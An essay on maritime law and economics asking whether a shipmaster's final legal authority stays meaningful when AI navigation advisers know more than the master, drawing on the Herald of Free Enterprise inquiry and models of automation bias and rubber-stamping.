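# Keeping final human authority meaningful when AI advisers hold the better information

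## The shipmaster's legal authority and the advisers around it

The master of a merchant ship commands it and is legally responsible for its safe operation. International rules give the master final authority over safety. If a master judges that the ship must slow down, turn back or stay in port, neither the owner nor the party paying for the voyage may forbid it. For most of the history of shipping, the master also knew the most about the ship and the water around it. That is less true now that software on the bridge can monitor every direction at once, day and night, and can calculate a collision risk or a route around a storm faster than an officer can.

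An AI adviser is a system that describes the situation or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a human. It may have better information than the person entitled to overrule it. The question is whether final authority still gives a shipmaster real control when the master depends on the adviser to know what is going on. This matters beyond shipping because many laws on AI rely on a human to make the final decision. Shipping is a good place to study the problem because its rules on final authority are short and fairly clear, and masters have always worked among people who knew things they did not.

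### The people around the master

Many shipowners hand the running of a ship to a managing company, and legal responsibility goes with the work. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for shipping, defines "Company" in its *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993) as whoever has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. This can be the owner, a manager, or a bareboat charterer, who hires the ship without a crew and runs it as if it were their own. An ordinary charterer hires the ship with its crew and chooses the cargo, the ports and the dates. Each company appoints a designated person ashore, who has direct access to top management, monitors the safety of the ships and acts as a link between the office and the people on board.

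Other advisers come from outside the company. A pilot boards near a port and guides the ship through waters that the master may never have seen, while the master stays in command. A vessel traffic service, run from shore by a port or coastal authority, tracks ships by radar and radio and gives them information, advice and sometimes instructions. A weather-routing firm sells forecasts and recommended ocean routes, often to the charterer, who usually pays for the fuel.

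The master has duties to several of these people at once. One company's *Job Description Master* (2025) describes the master as the "ultimate authority on board the ship", who may take whatever decision safety and the marine environment require. It also describes the master as the owner's direct representative, whose actions usually bind the owner and who must therefore protect the owner's interests. On most days, both roles call for the same decisions.

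### What an AI adviser does on the bridge

Machines have advised masters for decades. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) lists the equipment a ship must carry, by size. The Dutch government publishes the text in force on Overheid.nl as *Internationaal Verdrag voor de beveiliging van mensenlevens op zee, 1974*. A ship of 500 gross tonnage or more needs an automatic tracking aid, which plots other vessels to determine the risk of collision. From 3,000 gross tonnage, it also needs a second, functionally independent tracking aid. From 10,000 gross tonnage, the equipment must track at least 20 vessels automatically and simulate a trial manoeuvre, so that an officer can see what a turn would do before ordering it.

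The arithmetic inside a tracking aid is simple. Let **r** be the position of the other ship relative to one's own, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. If neither ship changes course or speed, the time to the closest approach is

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between the ships at that moment is |**r** + **v**t|. Suppose the other ship is six nautical miles ahead and half a mile to the right, and the two are on opposite courses at 12 knots each. They close at 24 knots, so they pass in 15 minutes, half a mile apart. An officer with a pencil and a few radar readings can get the same answer, which matters a good deal when the machine's answer looks odd.

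AI advisers take over more of the work. A neural network uses data from cameras, thermal imagers, radar and the automatic identification system, through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. The network detects contacts, including small boats that broadcast nothing and return only a weak radar echo. The system classifies the contacts, ranks them by collision risk and proposes a change of course or speed. Other systems plan the whole ocean passage, weighing weather against fuel and arrival time, and revise the route when the forecast changes.

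The officer gets a fuller picture sooner, but nobody on the bridge can any longer check by hand how a neural network classified a patch of pixels as a fishing boat or a wave. Looking out of the window may settle the matter in clear weather, but often will not in fog or at night.

Under SOLAS, all of this is equipment. The rule on tracking aids also allows "other means" of plotting vessels and determining collision risk if the flag state (the state whose flag the ship flies) approves them. An AI system could presumably qualify as required equipment under that rule, but it would still have no authority over the ship. Even the IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships keeps a human master.

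### The wording of the two rules

The master's final authority rests mainly on two provisions. One is paragraph 5.2 of the ISM Code, which requires the company's safety management system, the written procedures by which it runs its ships, to include "a clear statement emphasizing the Master's authority". The company must establish in that system that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" about safety and pollution prevention, and may ask for the company's help when necessary. This power is usually called the master's overriding authority.

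Paragraph 5.2 is an instruction to the company. Each company states the master's authority in its own manual and in its own words. For example, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), which runs research ships, describes its masters' authority at sea as "supreme and overriding".

The master's "overriding" authority extends to overriding the manual itself. Katharine Sweeney, a master mariner who audits safety systems, writes in a trade article, *The Master's Authority* (2016), that no company can foresee every situation, so the master must be free to depart from the company's procedures when the crew, the ship or the environment is in danger. In her example, a master wants to engage a salvage tug before the ship hits the rocks but cannot reach the office for approval, and having to wait for it would mean losing the ship.

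The other provision is SOLAS regulation V/34-1, "Master's discretion", set out in full in IMO's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004). The owner, the charterer, the operating company and "any other person" must not "prevent or restrict the master" in taking or carrying out a decision that, in the master's "professional judgement", is necessary to protect life at sea and the marine environment. This prohibition applies to everyone, whereas paragraph 5.2 obliges the company to announce the master's power.

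The standard in V/34-1 is the master's judgement, so the decision need not turn out to have been necessary. A master who turns back from a storm that later dies away has still acted within the rule, as long as the judgement was a professional one. The regulation does not define "professional" or list what a master must consult before deciding. A master who never looked at an available warning would have a weak claim to have used professional judgement. It is much less clear that the same applies to a master who read the AI adviser's warning and disbelieved it.

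### The Herald of Free Enterprise and the origin of the rules

The principle is older than the disaster people usually connect with it. In IMO's non-binding *Resolution A.443(XI)* (1979), member states invited governments to ensure that no shipowner or charterer constrained a master's necessary decisions on safety. They wrote that "economic and other pressures" should never interfere with such decisions. They also asked for protection against unjustifiable dismissal, including a right of appeal, for masters who had used their judgement properly.

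On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a summary by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, reports 193 deaths. Closing the doors took three minutes, according to the ship insurer UK P&I Club's *The capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, and the officers reportedly worked under constant pressure to leave as soon as the cargo was aboard. The officer in charge of loading went to his departure station without making sure the doors were shut.

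Justice Barry Sheen, who led the public inquiry, held the captain, the first officer and an assistant bosun partly responsible, but he also blamed the company. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* reported his finding that "the disease of sloppiness" had affected its management "from top to bottom".

One of the company's standing orders required heads of department to tell the master at once of any deficiency that might leave the ship unready for sea. If the master heard nothing, he was to assume at sailing time that the ship was ready "in all respects". *The MV Herald of Free Enterprise Capsized 30 Years Ago*, a retrospective on the gCaptain forum for seafarers, quotes the order from Sheen's report. Sheen found that the managers ashore did not understand many nautical matters and would not listen to their masters, who did understand them.

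The master still had the right to hold the ship in port, but the company's system treated silence as a report that all was well, so he had no reason to use that right. The pressure to leave on time made it less likely that anybody would check. A stronger statement of the master's authority, which the Herald is usually said to have led to, would not by itself have let him know that the doors were open.

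The IMO responded to both halves of the problem in *Resolution A.647(16)* (1989), which set out non-binding guidelines on safe management. Under these guidelines, the master had "overriding authority and discretion" to take whatever action he considered best for passengers, crew, ship and marine environment. The IMO also asked companies to recognise how their commercial decisions affected safety. It revised the guidelines in 1991 and adopted the ISM Code in 1993. Between 1989 and 1993, "responsibility" replaced "discretion" in the wording on the master, and the direct statement of the master's authority became an instruction to the company to make such a statement.

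The Code also required companies to define who does what, set up communication between ship and shore, and have the master verify that people on board follow the procedures. These are the parts that address what went wrong at Zeebrugge. The Code became binding when a new chapter IX of SOLAS took effect on 1 July 1998, according to IMO's *Safety management and safety culture*. It applied first to passenger ships, tankers and several other types. The remaining cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and above followed in 2002, according to *ISM compliance for tanker vessels* (2015), a note from Skuld, another ship insurer.

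The ban on interference developed separately. In 1995, governments added a version to SOLAS that covered only the safe navigation of the ship. A revision of SOLAS chapter V, in force from 2002, added the protection of the marine environment. The 2004 resolution then gave the rule its own regulation and replaced safe navigation with safety of life at sea, with effect from 1 July 2006. These changes were part of a package that dealt mostly with rescuing people in distress. The wider wording makes sense there because a master who diverts to pick up survivors is protecting life, but the diversion may have nothing to do with the safe navigation of the master's own ship.

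### How a state enforces the rule

A person who pressures a master can be prosecuted only if a state has made the interference an offence. The United Kingdom did so in the *Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, which put the 1995 version of the SOLAS rule into British law. The regulations bound the owner, charterer or manager of a ship and "any other person". They applied to British ships anywhere, foreign ships in British waters and British-registered hovercraft. Anyone who, without reasonable excuse, prevented or restricted a master's decision on safe navigation risked a fine or, on conviction in a higher court, up to two years in prison.

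An exception in the regulations preserved the rights and powers of pilots and harbour masters. A harbour master who lawfully ordered a ship to keep clear of a channel did not commit an offence, even if the shipmaster wanted to enter. Public authority over the port therefore limited the shipmaster's final authority.

The UK Government's *Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2002* revoked the earlier regulations and gathered the rules on navigation into one instrument. The law now in force is the UK Government's *Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2020*. A breach of V/34-1 is an offence by "the person responsible", with the same maximum of two years. The government has proposed new regulations for 2027. The UK Government's *Annex D Offences and Penalties Comparison Table between 2020 and 2026 Regs* shows that they would replace that phrase with a list of the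 owner, charterer, company or any other person responsible.

Under the British rules, unsafe navigation in breach of SOLAS regulation 34 is an offence by the master alone, and it also carries up to two years. The master therefore faces the same maximum penalty as anyone who interferes with the master's authority. SOLAS regulation 15 covers bridge design, the arrangement of navigational systems and bridge procedures. The table lists no offence for breaching it in either the 2020 regulations or the proposed ones, though the authorities can still detain a ship that falls short. A prosecutor who can charge a manager for forbidding the master to turn therefore cannot use this regulation to charge an owner whose bridge is so badly arranged that the master never sees the need to turn.

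An AI adviser is not "any other person" in any ordinary reading, and a court cannot send it to prison, but the people and companies behind it are persons. If a company installed a system that locked the master out of the steering, or that refused a course change until someone ashore agreed, the company would seem to have restricted the master just as if a manager had done it by telephone. A system that recommends a bad course but leaves the master in control of the steering does not prevent the master from choosing another.

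### The guarantee in its parts

The guarantee of "overriding authority" covers both what the master may do and what other people must do or refrain from doing. These parts are better considered separately, because AI advisers put pressure on some of them and hardly affect others.

The master has the power to decide on safety and pollution prevention, whoever in the company objects. The master does not need to persuade the office first, and neither provision requires the master to give reasons. Other parts of SOLAS do require reasons. In the convention text published by Overheid.nl, a master who decides not to help people in distress must enter the reason in the log, and a master who switches off the ship's long-range tracking signal for safety or security must tell the flag state and record why. V/34-1 has no equivalent, so an override, meaning a human decision that replaces or stops what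 an adviser proposes, needs no written defence at the time, though the master can be questioned about it later. Sweeney would rather explain herself to the company than to a formal US Coast Guard hearing, where her licence might be at stake.

Everyone else has a duty not to prevent or restrict the master from making the decision or carrying it out, and some equipment rules support this. Where a ship uses automatic steering in dense traffic, poor visibility or any other hazardous situation, the crew must be able to take manual control immediately, with a qualified helmsperson available without delay. The crew must also test the manual steering after long use of the automatic system. These rules help a master who has decided to take over, but they are less help in noticing when to do so.

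The company's duties to support the master are looser than summaries of the Code sometimes suggest. Paragraph 5.2 gives the master the authority to request assistance. The matching obligations are in paragraph 6.1, under which the company should give the master "the necessary support" to perform the master's duties safely, and section 8, under which the company's organisation should be able to respond to an emergency at any time. The quality of the help depends on the people providing it. *Responsibilities and authority of a ship's master regarding the ISM Code*, a practitioner's critique from the International Institute of Marine Surveying (IIMS), reports that a master joining a ship may find a bulky, almost generic safety manual, perhaps copied from another company's, and a designated person whom the crew hardly know. The article shows how the system can decay but gives no figures on how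 often it does.

In 1979 IMO asked governments to protect masters from dismissal, but V/34-1 has no such clause, so a master in most places must look for that protection in employment law or a contract. Sweeney accepts that a company may choose not to employ her again because of a decision she made as master. The ship insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs write in a training leaflet, *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, that some masters may hesitate to use the power "for fear of possible repercussions". They urge managers to promise support in advance, without any threat of consequences. The leaflet is advice, and a company would break no rule by ignoring it.

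### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only safety and the environment. Where a ship can choose between two safe ports, or two safe speeds, the choice is commercial, and the master normally follows the charterer's orders. This distinction is harder to apply in practice when a route is safe but rough, because the master and the charterer may disagree about whether the rough conditions justify taking another route. A dispute of this kind over the route across the Pacific reached the House of Lords in the Hill Harmony case.

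AI route planning makes it still harder to separate safety advice from commercial advice. A master can ask a human adviser which part of a recommendation is about the weather and which is about the fuel bill. A planning system typically combines both into one score and displays the route that scores best. The master has final authority over the route's safety, but may not be able to see how much extra risk it carries to save a day. If the company or the charterer chose the weights in that score, their commercial preference reaches the master as navigational advice, without anyone having given an order that the master could refuse.

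Neither provision gives the master a right to information, and this is the larger gap. Other parts of SOLAS do help keep the master informed. Besides the radars and tracking aids, they require ships to carry adequate, up-to-date charts, and they limit how much of the sea surface ahead the bow and cargo may hide from the bridge. "The necessary support" in the ISM Code could also sensibly be read to include whatever a master needs to judge an AI adviser's output. But the Code does not define the phrase, and its drafters were writing in 1993 for masters whose instruments displayed ranges and bearings.

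The equipment rules guard mainly against breakdown. The second tracking aid is a backup in case the first fails. In an integrated bridge system, the failure of one part must set off an alarm that the officer on watch can see and hear. Section 10 of the ISM Code requires companies to identify equipment whose "sudden operational failure" could create a hazard, and to test the standby arrangements. These rules work for an AI adviser that stops working, but not for one that keeps running and gives wrong advice, because nothing has failed in the sense that triggers the alarm. A second adviser may make the same error if the two share a camera or if the same company trained both on the same data.

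In that case the master needs independent evidence, meaning information about the situation that does not come through the adviser under scrutiny. A lookout's report of a contact that the AI adviser has missed is independent evidence, and so is a raw radar picture that the adviser has not filtered. A second screen that repeats the adviser's output does not check it. Neither paragraph 5.2 nor V/34-1 requires a company to give the master a source of independent evidence.

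Nothing guarantees the master time to check a recommendation either. A master who receives a warning 20 minutes before a possible collision can call a lookout, study the radar and try a small change of course. With 90 seconds left, the same master has the same legal power to accept or reject the recommendation, but little evidence to judge it by beyond the adviser's past record.

Situational awareness, a term from the study of human error, means knowing what is around you, what it means and what it will do next. A master in fog might know that there is a radar echo two miles off, understand that it is a ferry crossing from the right, and expect it to hold its course. An AI adviser can supply all of this information, but it can also supply only a recommendation, such as "turn 20 degrees to starboard", without the information the master needs to judge it.

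Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. In the first case, an officer sees a light that the system has not listed and decides it must be a reflection. In the second, which happens earlier and leaves less trace, the officer no longer goes to the window because the system has been right for months. Even attentive, well-trained officers can make either mistake, and busy ones will probably make it sooner.

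The standing order on the Herald was a rule of this second kind, written by managers before any computer was involved. It required the master to assume that there was no problem unless someone reported one. When an AI adviser lists no hazards, a master can easily make the same assumption. Doing so breaks no duty under V/34-1, because the master has still used professional judgement in deciding to sail, and nobody has prevented or restricted that decision.

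## Formal authority and real authority

The master of the Herald of Free Enterprise had the right to keep the ship in port but saw no reason to do so, because he did not know that its bow doors were open. Economists call the recognised right to make a decision formal authority, and effective control over the outcome real authority. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built the standard model of how formal and real authority come to be held by different people. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives in turn often approve whatever the divisions send them. A president controls only a small number of the decisions that the executive branch makes. The people at the top keep all their formal rights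 but mostly approve what others propose.

### Why a person who knows less says yes

In the model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects all look alike at first. One would suit the boss best and one the subordinate, but some are so bad that neither would want to pick at random. Each can investigate, which takes effort, and learns either everything about the projects or nothing.

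A boss whose investigation succeeds picks the best project, whatever the subordinate proposes. A boss who has learned nothing can pick blindly and risk disaster, do nothing and gain nothing, or accept the subordinate's proposal. A sensible boss accepts the proposal, which may not be the boss's favourite but is worth something because the interests of the two overlap. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and they say that the subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

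When a subordinate knows much more than the boss and wants roughly the same thing, an uninformed boss does better to rubber-stamp the subordinate's recommendation than to overrule it. A good AI adviser on a ship's bridge will often meet both conditions. It tracks more than the master can, and its designers presumably wanted to avoid collisions, as the master does.

Aghion and Tirole mention an exception in a footnote. If one of the projects the subordinate might propose would be worse for the boss than doing nothing, an ignorant boss can still extract information by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled that project out. This works only if the boss can verify what the subordinate reports. Aghion and Tirole call verifiable information hard, and information the boss must take on trust soft. A ship's master can demand the range and bearing behind a recommendation and compare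 them with the radar. A neural network's judgement that a patch of pixels is a wave is closer to soft information, and the master may learn very little by refusing to act until the system gives a justification.

Overload weakens the boss further, since a person responsible for many things has little time to learn about each. So does urgency. Aghion and Tirole model a boss who receives a proposal and must decide how long to check it while the benefit of acting drains away. Let *h* be the rate at which checking turns up the answer at the start, *T* the time for which the decision still matters, and α the share of the best possible benefit that the boss gets on average from the proposal as it stands. If the boss does not discount the future, the rule is to accept at once, without checking, whenever

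α / (1 − α) ≥ *hT*

Suppose an adviser proposes a route around a storm, α is 0.9, and the master would need about two hours on average to work out the best route alone, so *h* is 0.5 per hour. The left side is 9, so the master should accept immediately unless the choice of route matters for more than 18 hours. The model was made for product launches and fits a slow decision about a route better than a close encounter in fog, where a minute's delay may be harmless until the last moment and then disastrous. But it shows how it can be reasonable not to check a good adviser's proposal when the deadline is short.

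### A human decision right beside an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to include an AI. A principal, the person or firm that the work is for, must give the final say to either a human or an AI. On a ship, the principal is the company and the human is the master. Maritime law already gives the master the final say on safety, so the case in which the human decides matters most here.

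The symbols are these:

- *E* is the probability that the AI finds out what every option is worth. If it does, it proposes the option that is best for the company. If not, it proposes nothing.
- *e* is the human's effort, measured as the probability that the human finds out the same things independently.
- *g*(*e*) is what that effort costs the human. Each extra bit of effort costs more than the last, and *g*′(*e*) is the cost of the next bit.
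- *b* is the human's benefit from the option that the human likes best.
- β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *b* that the human gets from the AI's choice. It measures how far the AI's choice suits the human.
- *B* is the company's benefit from the option it likes best, and α is the fraction of *B* that it gets from the human's favourite.

The human chooses how hard to look before learning whether the AI has an answer. With probability *e* the human finds the answer and gets *b*. Otherwise the human relies on the AI, which has a proposal with probability *E*, worth β*b*. If neither has found anything, the human takes a neutral option worth zero. The human's expected payoff is therefore

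*eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*)

and the human's best choice of effort satisfies

(1 − *E*β)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

The left side is what the human gains by finding the answer. It is less than *b*, because the human could expect *E*β*b* from the AI without any effort. As the AI gets more reliable or its choices suit the human better, the left side shrinks, and the human puts in less effort.

With *b* = 1, *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2 and β = 0.9, the marginal disutility of effort is *e*, so *e* = 1 − 0.9*E*. The last column gives the effort the same human would make if the AI had the final say, which is 1 − *E*.

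| AI finds the answer (*E*) | Human finds the answer alone (*e*) | Human adopts the AI's proposal | Neither finds the answer | Human's effort if the AI decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

(Figures rounded to two places.)

With the weakest adviser, the human decides more than half of all cases using independent knowledge. With the best one, the human adopts the AI's proposal in 88% of cases. The human's legal position is the same in all three rows, but an adviser that is more capable and better aligned has left the right to decide with little practical effect. This happened without anyone breaking a rule, since the company did not restrict the human and the human behaved sensibly throughout.

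The decision right still has some effect on effort. At *E* = 0.99, a human with the final say makes an effort of 0.11, compared with 0.01 for one without it, which is eleven times as much but still low. The difference between the two columns is *E*(1 − β), and it comes entirely from cases in which the human would have chosen something other than what the AI proposes. If β were 1, so that the AI always proposed what the human would have wanted, the final say would add nothing to the human's effort. I expect β to be high for collision avoidance and lower for route planning, where the company's fuel bill affects the AI's choice and the master has to sail through the weather.

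Decisions still improve overall as the adviser gets better. The share of cases in which nobody finds the answer falls from 23% with the weakest adviser in the table to about 1% with the best. Acemoglu et al. (2026) make the same point about generative AI, arguing that decisions can improve even where it replaces human effort, since people may be making less effort because they can now decide well without it. But when the AI finds no answer, the human solves 55% of cases with the weakest adviser and only 11% with the best. Such cases are rare with the best adviser, but they are the ones for which the law keeps a human in command.

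### When a less reliable adviser serves the company better

By the same arithmetic, an AI that often fails to find the answer can leave the company worse off than having no AI. The company's expected benefit is *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*. If *B* = 1 and α = 0.9, this is 0.90 with no AI, because the human in this example then always finds the answer. It falls to 0.72 with an AI that finds the answer half the time, returns to 0.90 at *E* = 0.9, and reaches 0.98 at *E* = 0.99.

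The half-reliable AI does damage because the human cuts their searching by nearly half, while the AI often has nothing to offer. In this example, the company wants an AI only if *E* is at least α. If the company must use an AI that is less than 45% reliable, it would prefer an even less reliable one, because the human would then search harder.

Athey and colleagues go further and describe an "antagonistic" AI, which sometimes proposes options that the human particularly dislikes. The human searches harder to avoid falling back on them, and the company may benefit. They do not claim that this is generally wise, since a better AI always helps the company if human effort responds only weakly to it, or if the human and the company want sufficiently different things. The example also assumes that the unaided human always finds the answer, which is too generous. A shipowner who deliberately installed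 a poor collision warning to keep the officers awake would struggle to justify it after an accident. Still, the example matters for buying equipment, because a test of the adviser alone cannot establish how well the adviser and the master will perform together.

### Advice that stops a useful search

In the model above, the human and the company want somewhat different things, and the AI either knows everything or is silent. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its model has a decision-maker with a single set of goals, who receives advice that may be only partly informative, then chooses how much more information to buy before acting. The paper measures the quality of the final decision without subtracting the cost of the search. That is the right measure for a ship's passengers, who benefit from a careful check without having to make it.

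They prove that if the world can be in only two states, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, whatever the available actions and payoffs. The proof covers a broad family of search costs that depend on how much uncertainty the search removes. With two states, any belief can be expressed as a single number, such as the probability that a ship is on a collision course. Advice can raise or lower that number and change how much more the decision-maker wants to learn, but it cannot lead them to investigate a different question.

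With three states, it can do harm. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. There is a 0.3 probability that the patient has a low-risk condition, a 0.6 probability of a condition that makes treatment harmful, and a 0.1 probability of a severe condition. Treatment is worth 1 in the first case, −3 in the second and 3 in the third. Not treating is always worth 0.

Treating everyone would be worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2 on average, so the doctor would treat no one without further information. Tests are worth buying because the doctor's best plan costs 0.244 in testing and produces decisions worth 0.364, for a net value of 0.120.

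Now an AI identifies the severe condition perfectly. In the 10% of cases that it flags, the doctor treats at once and gains 3, which contributes 0.300 to the average. In the other 90%, the severe condition is ruled out, leaving a one-third chance of the low-risk condition and a two-thirds chance of the harmful case. Treating these patients without testing would be worth −1.67 on average, and testing could at best find the low-risk patients, who gain only 1 each. That gain no longer justifies the cost of the tests, so the doctor stops testing and treats no one in this group.

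The value of decisions has fallen by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. But the doctor is better off, with a net value of 0.300 instead of 0.120, because the doctor no longer pays for testing. The AI made no mistakes, and the doctor interpreted its output correctly. Patients with the low-risk condition are worse off because the doctor no longer finds them while looking for severe cases.

A bridge system that identified every large ship perfectly could have the same effect on the detection of small boats, if officers had been finding them while searching for both. This depends on the stakes and on how much effort looking takes. Chen and colleagues offer proofs and constructed examples, but no data on how often such cases arise. In a second example, with three high-stakes categories and one routine one, advice draws attention towards the routine category but lowers the quality of decisions by only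 0.6%. Under the standard measure of the effort needed to acquire information, advice never does harm if all the categories matter equally.

They also show that wherever harmful advice exists, there is a way of making advice steadily more informative that first makes decisions worse and then better. Decisions are always best with full information. A company that upgrades its bridge systems one version at a time may go through a period when each new version makes decisions worse.

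### What recruiters did with better AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the effect on effort in an early field experiment. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on mathematical ability. An international skills test had measured the applicants' ability, so he could mark every decision right or wrong. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always, and he told them how accurate their tool was. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the main analysis left out 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check.

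Recruiters followed the more accurate tools more often, in about 53%, 74% and 85% of cases by his estimates. Without AI, they spent about 20 seconds on each application. The 75% tool made them spend about 10 seconds more, while the 85% tool left the time about the same. Recruiters in all groups clicked for more information about equally often. The experiment therefore does not really show that good AI made people less attentive than they were without it.

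The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the title suggests. On simple right-or-wrong decisions, recruiters scored 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the 75% tool and 74.4% with the 85% tool. The gap between the two tools could easily be chance. The weaker tool's advantage appears only on a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence, and even there it is borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% tool would have done far better without a recruiter. He also notes that the instructions used slightly different words to praise the two tools, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. He expects the effect on time to replicate, but not the effect on accuracy.

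The recruiters with the near-perfect tool are also a problem for the theory, because they deferred less than it predicts. An uninformed decision-maker in the models would have accepted all of the tool's advice. The recruiters knew the tool was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected its advice in roughly 15% of cases and finished with an accuracy of about 85%. Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with this tool and better with the 75% tool, apparently because they relied more on their own judgement in both cases. Shipmasters are experienced, so they may also keep more real authority than the models predict, and sometimes use it badly.

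Later work has found both tendencies in the same people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. According to the paper, the best policy automates the cases in which the AI is confident. A shipping company cannot adopt that policy for safety decisions without taking the final say away from the master.

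*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams of people and AI systems answering quiz-style questions. The teams got 81.7% of the answers right, compared with slightly more than a third for the humans alone and about three quarters for the best AI on the team. The humans contributed by choosing well between the AI answers. A count of overrides misses this contribution and would suggest that the humans had almost no real authority, since only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses. Aghion and Tirole had already warned against reading too much into such counts, because a subordinate who expects a proposal to be refused may never make it.

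### Liability, effort and confident errors

The threat of prison gives a master a reason to check the adviser's work, but that reason weakens as the adviser improves, because the master expects to be punished less often. Liability can enter the model of Athey and colleagues as a penalty on the human whenever nobody finds the answer, which adds (1 − *E*) times the penalty's size to the human's incentive to search. A penalty of 0.5 raises the human's effort from 0.55 to 0.80 beside the weakest adviser in the table, from 0.19 to 0.24 beside the middle one, and from 0.109 to 0.114 beside the best. A much larger penalty would raise effort more, but it might also make people unwilling to take command.

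Experiments with financial incentives are not encouraging either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. However, a small bonus is very different from the threat of a criminal trial, so the result is weak evidence of how masters would respond to that threat.

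Companies also have reasons to check AI too little. In the model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each firm pays the full cost of verifying the AI it uses but receives only a small part of the benefit, so firms verify too little whenever liability is imperfect. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study how to divide liability between the manufacturer, who chooses the AI's accuracy, and the user, who chooses how much effort to make. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a provider can prove its human oversight is real only by promising to pay when that oversight fails. That promise has value only if the client can prove the failure, the provider can afford to pay and a court will enforce the full amount.

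Focusing on effort may also be a mistake. All these models assume that a person who tries hard enough will find the answer, but a ship's master in fog whose only source of information is the adviser can try very hard and learn nothing. How hard it is to check also matters, not just the will to check. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues accepted more of the AI's errors when correcting them meant extra work. In the model, halving the cost of effort doubles the human's effort beside the best adviser, from 0.11 to 0.22, a far larger increase than the penalty achieved.

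Even a diligent master can combine the evidence wrongly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines people who treat overlapping information as independent. If the master and the AI adviser both rely on the same radar, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, and a master who counts the radar evidence twice may do worse with the adviser than without it. The paper cites earlier work in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some conditions, because the radiologists combined the predictions poorly with their own findings.

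The assumption that the adviser is never confidently wrong fits a ship's bridge least well. In the basic model of Athey and colleagues, the AI either has the right answer or makes no proposal. Their variant for a biased AI can accommodate errors. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is wrong and causes the human a loss of 10, ten times the benefit of a good outcome. When working with the best adviser, a human who knows this doubles their effort from 0.11 to 0.22 but still accepts 78% of the wrong proposals. A human who believes the adviser makes no such errors keeps their effort at 0.11 and accepts 89%.

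Much therefore depends on what the master believes about the adviser's errors, and a master who seldom checks has few chances to learn about them. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One said that catching an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and led to more careful checking. A master who has never caught the adviser in an error cannot easily tell whether it has made none or whether nobody was checking.

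## Commercial pressure on the master

When a master catches an adviser's error, correcting it can mean slowing down, waiting outside a port or taking a longer route. Each of these costs money, and whoever bears the cost often has a say in whether the master keeps the job. A master with good evidence and an undisputed right to decide may therefore still be deterred from using that right.

### How a delay becomes the master's problem

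Under a time charter, the charterer pays the owner a daily rate (the hire) and also pays for fuel, so an extra day at sea adds to both costs. A charterer who blames the master for the delay can deduct the money from the hire, which leaves the owner to accept the loss or go to arbitration. Although the master pays nothing, their next contract depends on people who may lose money over the delay.

Charterers can also complain to the owner about the master. Many dry cargo charters use the New York Produce Exchange (NYPE) form. Its clause 9, reproduced in the legal textbook *Time Charters*, requires an owner who receives such a complaint to investigate and, "if necessary, make a change in the appointments".

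Ports also impose deadlines. A ship that misses high water may wait half a day for the next one, and a ship that arrives late may lose its turn at the berth. A New Zealand appeal judgment published by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, describes a master with 36 years at sea whose ship had just under 48 hours to get from Yokohama to Busan. The route passed through the Kanmon Strait, which is narrow and has a significant current, and he wanted to reach it at a favourable point of the tide. About 14 hours out, he realised he was behind schedule and left the usual route.

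Fear of losing their jobs can lead people to spend their own money to avoid a delay. In one of the Cardiff University interviews behind *Theft and extortion common experiences, say seafarers* (2020), a seafarer described a supervisor who handed over his own money in a port because he feared that a delay might get him dismissed. A company can create this fear without dismissing anyone, by not offering the next contract.

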